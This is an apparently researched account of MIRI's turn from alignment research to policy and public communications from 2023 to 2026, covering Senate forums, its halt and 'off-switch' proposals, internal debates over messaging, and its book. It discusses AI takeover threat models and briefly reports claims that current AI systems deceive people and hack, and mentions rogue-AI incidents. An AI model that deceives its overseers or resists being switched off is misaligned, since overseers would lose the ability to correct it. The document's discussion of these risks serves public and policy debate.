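Bourgon spoke for MIRI on 6 December, at the eighth of nine AI forums that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held with three other senators. Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023) described the sessions as closed-door and listed a trade union federation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among those taking part. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer set aside the first hour for long-term risks and the second for possible solutions. He began by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability they put on AI causing a catastrophe, and their "p(hope)", in thirty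 seconds or less. Some of those present told the news site Tech Policy Press that it was surreal to hear the term at a Senate forum, but Bourgon found it encouraging.

Participants submitted written statements of up to five pages. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) made the argument in more familiar terms than Yudkowsky usually did. He said his wife's graphic design business might soon fail because of AI image generators. He quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton on the poor record of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones, and pointed out that humans have wiped out many species without hating them. He said that present-day AI posed no existential threat, but that human extinction was the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment, which might take several generations of research.

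His proposals were also more detailed than the TIME article's:

- Congress would ideally create an office with the power to license frontier AI. In the meantime, companies would have to test their systems for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the government's AI Safety Institute, which could be given the power to stop a project in a national security emergency.
- The United States would lead a coalition whose members agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until there is a scientific consensus that it is safe. Export controls would keep advanced chips, and the means to make them, from countries outside it.
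- A government registry would record where advanced chips are, who owns them and what they are used for. The government would also explore an alliance to confine frontier AI hardware to a limited number of monitored clusters, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

The last condition and the central aim both come directly from Yudkowsky's article. The main difference is in how to deal with countries that refuse to join. Yudkowsky would have bombed their data centres if necessary, whereas Bourgon wanted to deny them chips. Denying chips is much easier to propose to a senator, but it works only as long as those countries cannot make or smuggle enough of their own. Soares's distrust of bureaucracy does not necessarily extend to Bourgon's licensing office. His objection applied to a world in which scientists did not fully understand what they were dealing with, and the coalition would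 wait until they agreed that they did.

Schumer's question showed that senators would listen to talk of extinction, but they heard the opposite view at the same forum. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and investor, called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023).

Bourgon also discussed MIRI's proposals that month on POLITICO Tech. A member of the Existential Risk Observatory praised him as grounded and reasonable in the interview. The member thought the tone of the TIME piece was not professional enough and hoped Bourgon could nudge Yudkowsky toward his own style, although the piece had done well in the Observatory's own survey.

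### A new leadership

Bourgon had been MIRI's chief operating officer for about seven years and already handled most of its daily business. He took over the senior role from Soares on a trial basis in February 2023 and officially in June, and MIRI announced the change in October. Soares became president, and Yudkowsky became chair of the board to reflect the influence his views already had. The three men disagreed about which technical research was promising, so the board gave each a separate research budget.

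Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he had seen few hopeful paths, but that public awareness of AI had since opened some new ones. He thought Bourgon was better placed to take advantage of them. In the discussion under the announcement, Bourgon said that Soares and Yudkowsky showed their despair openly, and that it had been rough for MIRI to get so much of it from both its chief executive and its founder.

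Gretta Duleba became MIRI's communications manager after managing large software teams at Google and then retraining as a relationship counsellor. She took on the job in stages, so accounts of when she started differ. She helped edit the TIME article in March as an outsider, began full-time work in September, according to Howe, and was publicly announced in October. The announcement described her as working with Rob Bensinger, Colm Ó Riain, Soares, Yudkowsky and others. Howe counted only Duleba and Bensinger as the communications team at the start of 2024, and wrote that Bensinger had done this work largely alone since 2014. Every interview and article by Yudkowsky in the 2023 log therefore came out before MIRI had a full-time communications manager.

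Duleba said MIRI had learned from seven months of media appearances and polling that the public was "far more receptive" to arguments about extinction than the staff had expected. They were used to people in technology rejecting those arguments, and had wrongly assumed everyone else would too. Duleba wrote, "I think it's time to freak them out." She hoped public demand would lead to laws limiting the training of frontier AI and the sale of the chips it needs. She did not say which polls she meant. People who choose to listen to a long interview about AI may also be unusually open to its message.

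Staff also found that the public asked simpler questions than they were used to. Reporters often asked why people could not just unplug a dangerous AI, and most of the couple of dozen questions on MIRI's list were about as hard as that one. Duleba concluded that answering them did not require a research background.

One commenter thought MIRI should also have a policy division, because Congress was unusually eager to learn about AI. Duleba replied that MIRI's status as a charity limited how much it could spend on policy work, and that it advised allied groups instead. The commenter answered that a charity can easily set up a sister organisation without those limits. Bourgon said that dealing directly with policymakers was also "pretty far outside of our area of expertise".

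### Policy and communications before research

In January 2024, Bourgon set out the new priorities in MIRI's mission and strategy update. MIRI would seek an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, use communications to support that aim, and continue some research. Policy and communications would probably rank above research. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to halt progress later.

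Bourgon admitted that policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan MIRI knew of looked worse. A research effort, for example, might take generations, but in an autumn 2023 poll MIRI's own researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI.

One MIRI staff member disagreed with the change and argued in a footnote that research was still what MIRI did best in the medium to long term. This person thought the world needed technical evidence aimed at regulators, scientific advisers and AI companies more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public, and expected influencing the companies to achieve more than new laws over the next one to three years.

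Most commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum welcomed the change, but one feared that their agreement would do harm. He wrote that those who agreed had little political power, though some of them might have helped solve the technical problem. He predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put people off research.

The update partly answers the critic's worry. MIRI kept funding alignment research, though Bourgon doubted that it could produce results unless policy first gave researchers more time. But a halt would help only if people used the time well, so the worry would still matter if the campaign succeeded. Soares and Yudkowsky had less reason to share it, since both wanted to make humans smarter before anyone attempted alignment.

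## The 2024 communications strategy and how it was carried out

On 29 May 2024, MIRI published a communications strategy written by Gretta Duleba. Its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In January, MIRI had called communications "instrumental support" for its policy work, and Duleba planned them for that purpose.

She expected politicians' usual trading of concessions to weaken most bills meant to keep humanity alive so much that they would no longer work. She thought politicians would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone, "including their children". MIRI still wanted people to build smarter-than-human AI one day, once they knew how to do it safely.

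In the meantime, MIRI repeated its smaller request from January for an "off-switch". It now specified international controls on computing power, with procedures for using them worked out in advance. In MIRI's thread on LessWrong, someone involved in a United Nations advisory body on AI wrote that the body's interim report also recommended off-switches, although the rest of the report assumed that AI would not matter much any time soon. Another commenter thought an off-switch would work for a few large data centres but not for models that anyone can download and run at home, which he expected to cause the first serious harm.

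A third commenter doubted that stopping large training runs would gain much time, because researchers also make AI more capable by improving their methods, often in small experiments that a halt would not affect. The commenter estimated that a halt would less than double the time left. Duleba answered that officials who really understood the problem could adapt the rules, and that even a little extra time might be enough to make some humans smarter, as Yudkowsky and Soares hoped. But she called the proposals "an incredible longshot" and added, "we mostly just expect to die." When someone objected that a strategy post ought to mention this, she agreed that perhaps she should have repeated it from the January update.

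### Audiences, channels and products

Policymakers and their staff were the main audience. Some of them can't judge MIRI's claims for themselves, so Duleba also wanted to reach the people who advise them, especially those with experience in national security. She did not expect to win over a large majority of recognised AI experts, or think she had to. She wanted to reach the general public partly because elected politicians want to please voters and are more likely to regulate if the public demands it. MIRI would also keep talking to technical people, who were its most convinced supporters and the only ones able to hold its arguments to a high standard.

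The plan was vaguer about how anything would reach a senator. Duleba said her team would recruit test readers from the right circles and mostly leave delivery to others. When a commenter pressed her for details, she declined to give more.

MIRI had tried opinion pieces, podcasts and interviews, and found it hard to measure which worked. Duleba wanted to keep all of them and add books, videos and possibly film. She divided the material into "wave" content, which responds to the news and soon goes out of date, and "rock" content, which stays useful for years. For example, someone who has never thought about extinction risk might hear MIRI on a talk show (wave), look it up and find its website or a book (rock), and come away better informed and more worried. They might then follow MIRI on social media or subscribe to its newsletter, where new wave content would keep reminding them of the problem.

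Duleba said these were standard tactics and that she had only made up the names. She mapped the steps to see where MIRI was losing people, and found work to do almost everywhere. Yudkowsky supplied a great deal of wave content in 2023, but listeners who looked MIRI up found an out-of-date website. Duleba therefore started with rock content and planned three products: a new website for newcomers, a short book for general readers, and an online reference for the detail the book would leave out.

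She also said the team would not organise protests, because others were already doing so, although some staff took part in their own time. It would not build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because MIRI thought it would be too late by the time anyone could demonstrate the worst ones. It also would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous. MIRI already had too little of his time and energy, and hoped to invest heavily in a different spokesperson.

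### The argument over bluntness

Several people had told Duleba that MIRI should be more diplomatic, stay well inside the Overton window and save up its credibility. She gave three reasons for refusing:

- Many organisations already took the pragmatic approach. Their staff often agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public, so somebody needed to say the whole thing.
- Audiences are numb to ordinary political talk and know when someone is manipulating them.
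- MIRI was asking for drastic measures, and a softened message would not persuade anyone to take them. Duleba thought this was probably the most important reason.

Some evidence supports the first reason. One commenter thought that American policymakers had heard they should fear AI because of bioweapons, but had not heard clear arguments about AI taking over. In 2025, when MIRI was collecting endorsements for its book, MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* reported that its writer had assumed many people privately found the threat credible but far fewer would endorse such a blunt title. The writer now thought this "might be much less true".

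The second reason persuaded fewer people. A commenter pointed out that experienced political advisers also know that audiences discount political talk, yet still recommend caution. MIRI had not weighed the chance that people would ignore it, turn against it or make AI a partisan issue. A MIRI staff member replied that slowly collecting allies suits some causes, but AI risk needs several countries to act with unprecedented speed. The commenter expected AI to take longer and had more faith in governments, so preferred not to gamble. If MIRI is right about the deadline, a campaign that needs decades will fail, but that does not show that bluntness works faster.

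Another commenter worried about polarisation because a halt would need nearly everyone's cooperation. The commenter thought the campaign could do more harm than good if opponents hardened their position and persuaded even one important government not to take part. The commenter advised MIRI to focus on raising concern among the least concerned people rather than the average, and to make Rob Bensinger its chief spokesperson.

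The harshest critic compared MIRI to a doomsday cult and argued that people play the political game because nothing else works. The critic said MIRI should start with the public's worries about jobs, copyright, privacy and low-quality AI content. Someone replied that the danger of creating a more capable species is easy to grasp, since few people would feel safe if more capable aliens arrived. The critic was unconvinced and noted that much of humanity believes it is already in touch with a benevolent higher intelligence.

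MIRI's claim to be a straight shooter also came under attack, over whether it was honest to tell the public that AI would kill everyone. A commenter who works full time on AI risk argued that an AI that took over might well spare people, because it cared about them slightly or had reasons resembling a trade, and keeping them alive would take very few of its resources. The commenter put the chance of extinction after a complete takeover at 20%, and the chance of more than a billion people dying or suffering something as bad at 50%. Yudkowsky and Soares had themselves discussed odd exceptions to everyone dying, such as an AI that stores scans of human brains and sells them to aliens.

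Duleba answered that nobody would find these scenarios reassuring and that she didn't want to spend "weirdness points" on them. Another commenter noted that she had just promised not to hoard such points. A colleague gave a better answer, saying he would not be comfortable with such confident language if he thought there was even a 10% chance of humans getting a small future of their own. He thought the chance was far lower, and said MIRI should change its message if it changed its mind. He added that he would not expect the less pessimistic people at MIRI to use those words.

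Other critics thought MIRI was sincere but wrong. Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the 2025 critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, put the chance of extinction from AI this century below 20% and complained that MIRI rarely made new predictions that anyone could check beforehand. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the optimists' theories lead to the same predictions as MIRI's until it is nearly too late, so the lack of a test counts no more against MIRI than against the optimists. But he thought some others in the field had better records of concrete forecasts. Barnett also feared that a worldwide halt could raise the risk, because enforcing one would concentrate so much power.

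### A slow first year

Duleba told commenters that failure would mean MIRI ending 2024 still dependent on a few key people and still turning away good press requests, with the book stuck and the new website somehow worse than the old one. She hoped instead that new staff would be able to write for MIRI without getting important things wrong.

She had hired three people by then. According to Howe, Harlan Stewart joined in February as a generalist, and Howe and Joe Rogero joined in late April as writers. The public saw little of them that year. The media requested somewhat fewer interviews than in 2023, and the three appearances Howe highlighted were all by Yudkowsky: a panel on the ideas site iai.tv, PBS News Hour, and a conversation with the scientist Stephen Wolfram on Machine Learning Street Talk. The website missed its 2024 launch dates mainly because the text was difficult to write, but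 also because of trouble with developers and changes of strategy.

Staff agreed about the danger and the need for a halt, but disagreed about what audiences would understand. Senior staff had spent years watching clever people in their own circles misread MIRI's arguments, and wrote to prevent those misreadings. The new writers were used to ordinary audiences. Howe had taught school English for nineteen years, as he wrote in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*. Each group doubted that the other's approach would work, and by spring Duleba thought these doubts were a major obstacle to publishing anything.

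A staff retreat in August settled some open questions. Rogero tried out services that test messages quickly, and Duleba held long conversations with people who knew varying amounts about AI. These gave MIRI new hypotheses, which Howe said still needed testing. At the end of the year Duleba stopped managing the team to work with Yudkowsky, and Duncan Sabien took over some of her duties. Some staff were disappointed by how little they had published. For 2025 they planned to err toward publishing promptly, even when they were not fully happy with the wording.

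Even with the change of strategy, MIRI projected costs of $5.6 million for 2024, near the bottom of its annual range of $5.4 million to $7.7 million from 2019 to 2023.

### The book

The large project that Howe could not yet discuss was probably *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, which came out in September 2025. MIRI (2025) described it as the focus of that year's efforts to raise the alarm. The book's online supplements cover objections at greater length, much as Duleba had planned for the reference work to do.

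The book became a New York Times bestseller. MIRI (2025) reported on social media that it reached seventh place on the combined list and eighth among hardcovers. These rankings show that the book sold well against its competitors, but they are weaker evidence of how many people it reached outside MIRI's supporters, who had organised to help it. MIRI (2026) later told them that without their help "we might never have gotten on" the list.

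In its December newsletter, MIRI (2025) cited praise for the book from the television host Whoopi Goldberg, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the economist Ben Bernanke, and noted that The New Yorker and Audible had put it among the year's best. Support from both left and right is some evidence, at least so far, against the fear that blunt talk would make extinction risk a partisan issue.

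Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for Asterisk magazine, was much less impressed. She found it more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent". Her main complaint was that the argument had not changed when the technology did. In 2008 Yudkowsky had imagined AI that programmers would write by hand, and for years he was sceptical of neural networks. Today's AI learns from human writing, which she thought might give it human values. A critic quoted her review at length under MIRI's fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

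Sabien replied that the type of AI had never mattered much to the argument. He said Yudkowsky had guessed wrong about which methods would work, but had always thought it far easier to build a powerful system that doesn't care about people than one that does. In Sabien's view, neural networks made matters worse because their builders understand them less well than hand-written programs. A commenter answered that Sabien was defending the modest claim that AI will be hard to make safe, while the book claims that it will very probably kill everyone. The commenter argued that MIRI has to show in detail how real AI systems work to get from the first claim to the second. Sabien denied that he had changed the claim and said that current systems already deceive people and hack, as MIRI had predicted.

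### Soares becomes the spokesperson

The book also changed who spoke for MIRI. Yudkowsky and Soares gave interviews to CNN, ABC, NPR, CBS, The Ezra Klein Show and others, and this time Soares did most of the media work. When a commenter on the strategy post asked whether MIRI was still looking for a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, the reply was that "Nate is that spokesperson" and that MIRI was "actively passing the torch".

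Soares continued to make frequent public appearances in 2026. According to MIRI's June newsletter, *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), he spoke at a CNBC summit for chief executives and gave long interviews to two British outlets, Novara Media and Americano. A clip from his book talk at Harvard went viral on TikTok. MIRI said a survey before and after the talk showed that it had made an impression, but gave no figures. Soares also sat on a panel hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, whom a commenter had cited in 2024 when advising MIRI on the kind of spokespeople to find. Tyson closed the evening by declaring his support for a treaty banning superintelligence.

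Malo Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons in late 2025 and appeared on Fox News in 2026. He was due to debate Dean Ball at Yale on whether to ban superintelligence, but Ball's travel was delayed, so the event became a conversation with Bourgon alone.

### Money and new projects in 2026

Duleba had announced a fundraiser for 2024, but MIRI did not hold one until December 2025, when it had enough money for 15 months. It aimed to raise $6 million and received just over $1.6 million from donors, plus $1.6 million in matching funds (MIRI, 2025). MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that 195 new donors gave 38% of the money raised. That may reflect the book's publicity, though the figure doesn't show why they gave. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to close the gap, and soon afterwards Dustin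 Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million, more than MIRI had spent in any year from 2019 to 2023.

MIRI put more work into wave content, which Duleba had called a weakness in 2024. By June it had started AI StopWatch, which publishes news and commentary seven days a week, with a daily digest and a podcast. StopWatch also covers jobs, robots, privacy and low-quality AI content, and MIRI hopes that readers who come for those subjects will stay for the long-term risks. This followed part of the advice of the critic who compared MIRI to a cult, but MIRI did not soften its demand. That spring it also published an article in The Hill calling on the American government to lead a worldwide halt.

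MIRI also promoted other people's work. It asked supporters to fill cinemas for *The AI Doc*, a documentary released in March 2026, although its only involvement in the film was interviews with two of its staff. The film sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days, which was very good for a documentary but, as MIRI admitted, not a critical mass. The June newsletter advertised a protest march in San Francisco. MIRI had declined to invest in protests two years earlier, and there is no sign that it organised this one.

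In September the engineer Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. Some AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees called for a possible slowdown. MIRI cited these events and a series of incidents involving rogue AI in an update, where it wrote, "The global conversation on AI has begun." By early December its website also carried a policy statement by Aaron Scher, endorsed by Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky, and a memo on why people may soon be unable to unplug a rogue AI.

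### Public opinion and Congress

In October 2026, the polling centre AP-NORC reported that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. People can think this without wanting a worldwide halt, and the finding does not show where they got the idea. By then they had plenty of sources besides MIRI, including the incidents and the AI companies' own employees.

Anthropic moved toward MIRI's smaller request in June, when it wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI development. That option resembles the off-switch MIRI proposed in 2024. MIRI reported the statement but did not claim credit for it.

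MIRI's clearest contact with a legislator was with Senator Bernie Sanders. According to a summary of its March newsletter, *MIRI Newsletter 125*, Yudkowsky and Soares briefed him, and Representative Brad Sherman held up their book at a January hearing. On 30 April Sanders hosted an online forum on the existential threat of AI, where he said Congress had had "no serious discussion" of it. In September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. The magazine Reason reported that the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

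The bill is closer to MIRI's demand than anything Bourgon heard at the Senate in 2023. Its sponsor, Sanders, had listened to MIRI's leaders, but he had also cited many other experts, and there is no evidence that MIRI prompted the bill or helped to write it. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Duleba had feared that Congress would weaken proposals in this way, although the narrower ban would still cover the threshold that Yudkowsky had described on Bankless as the most obvious.
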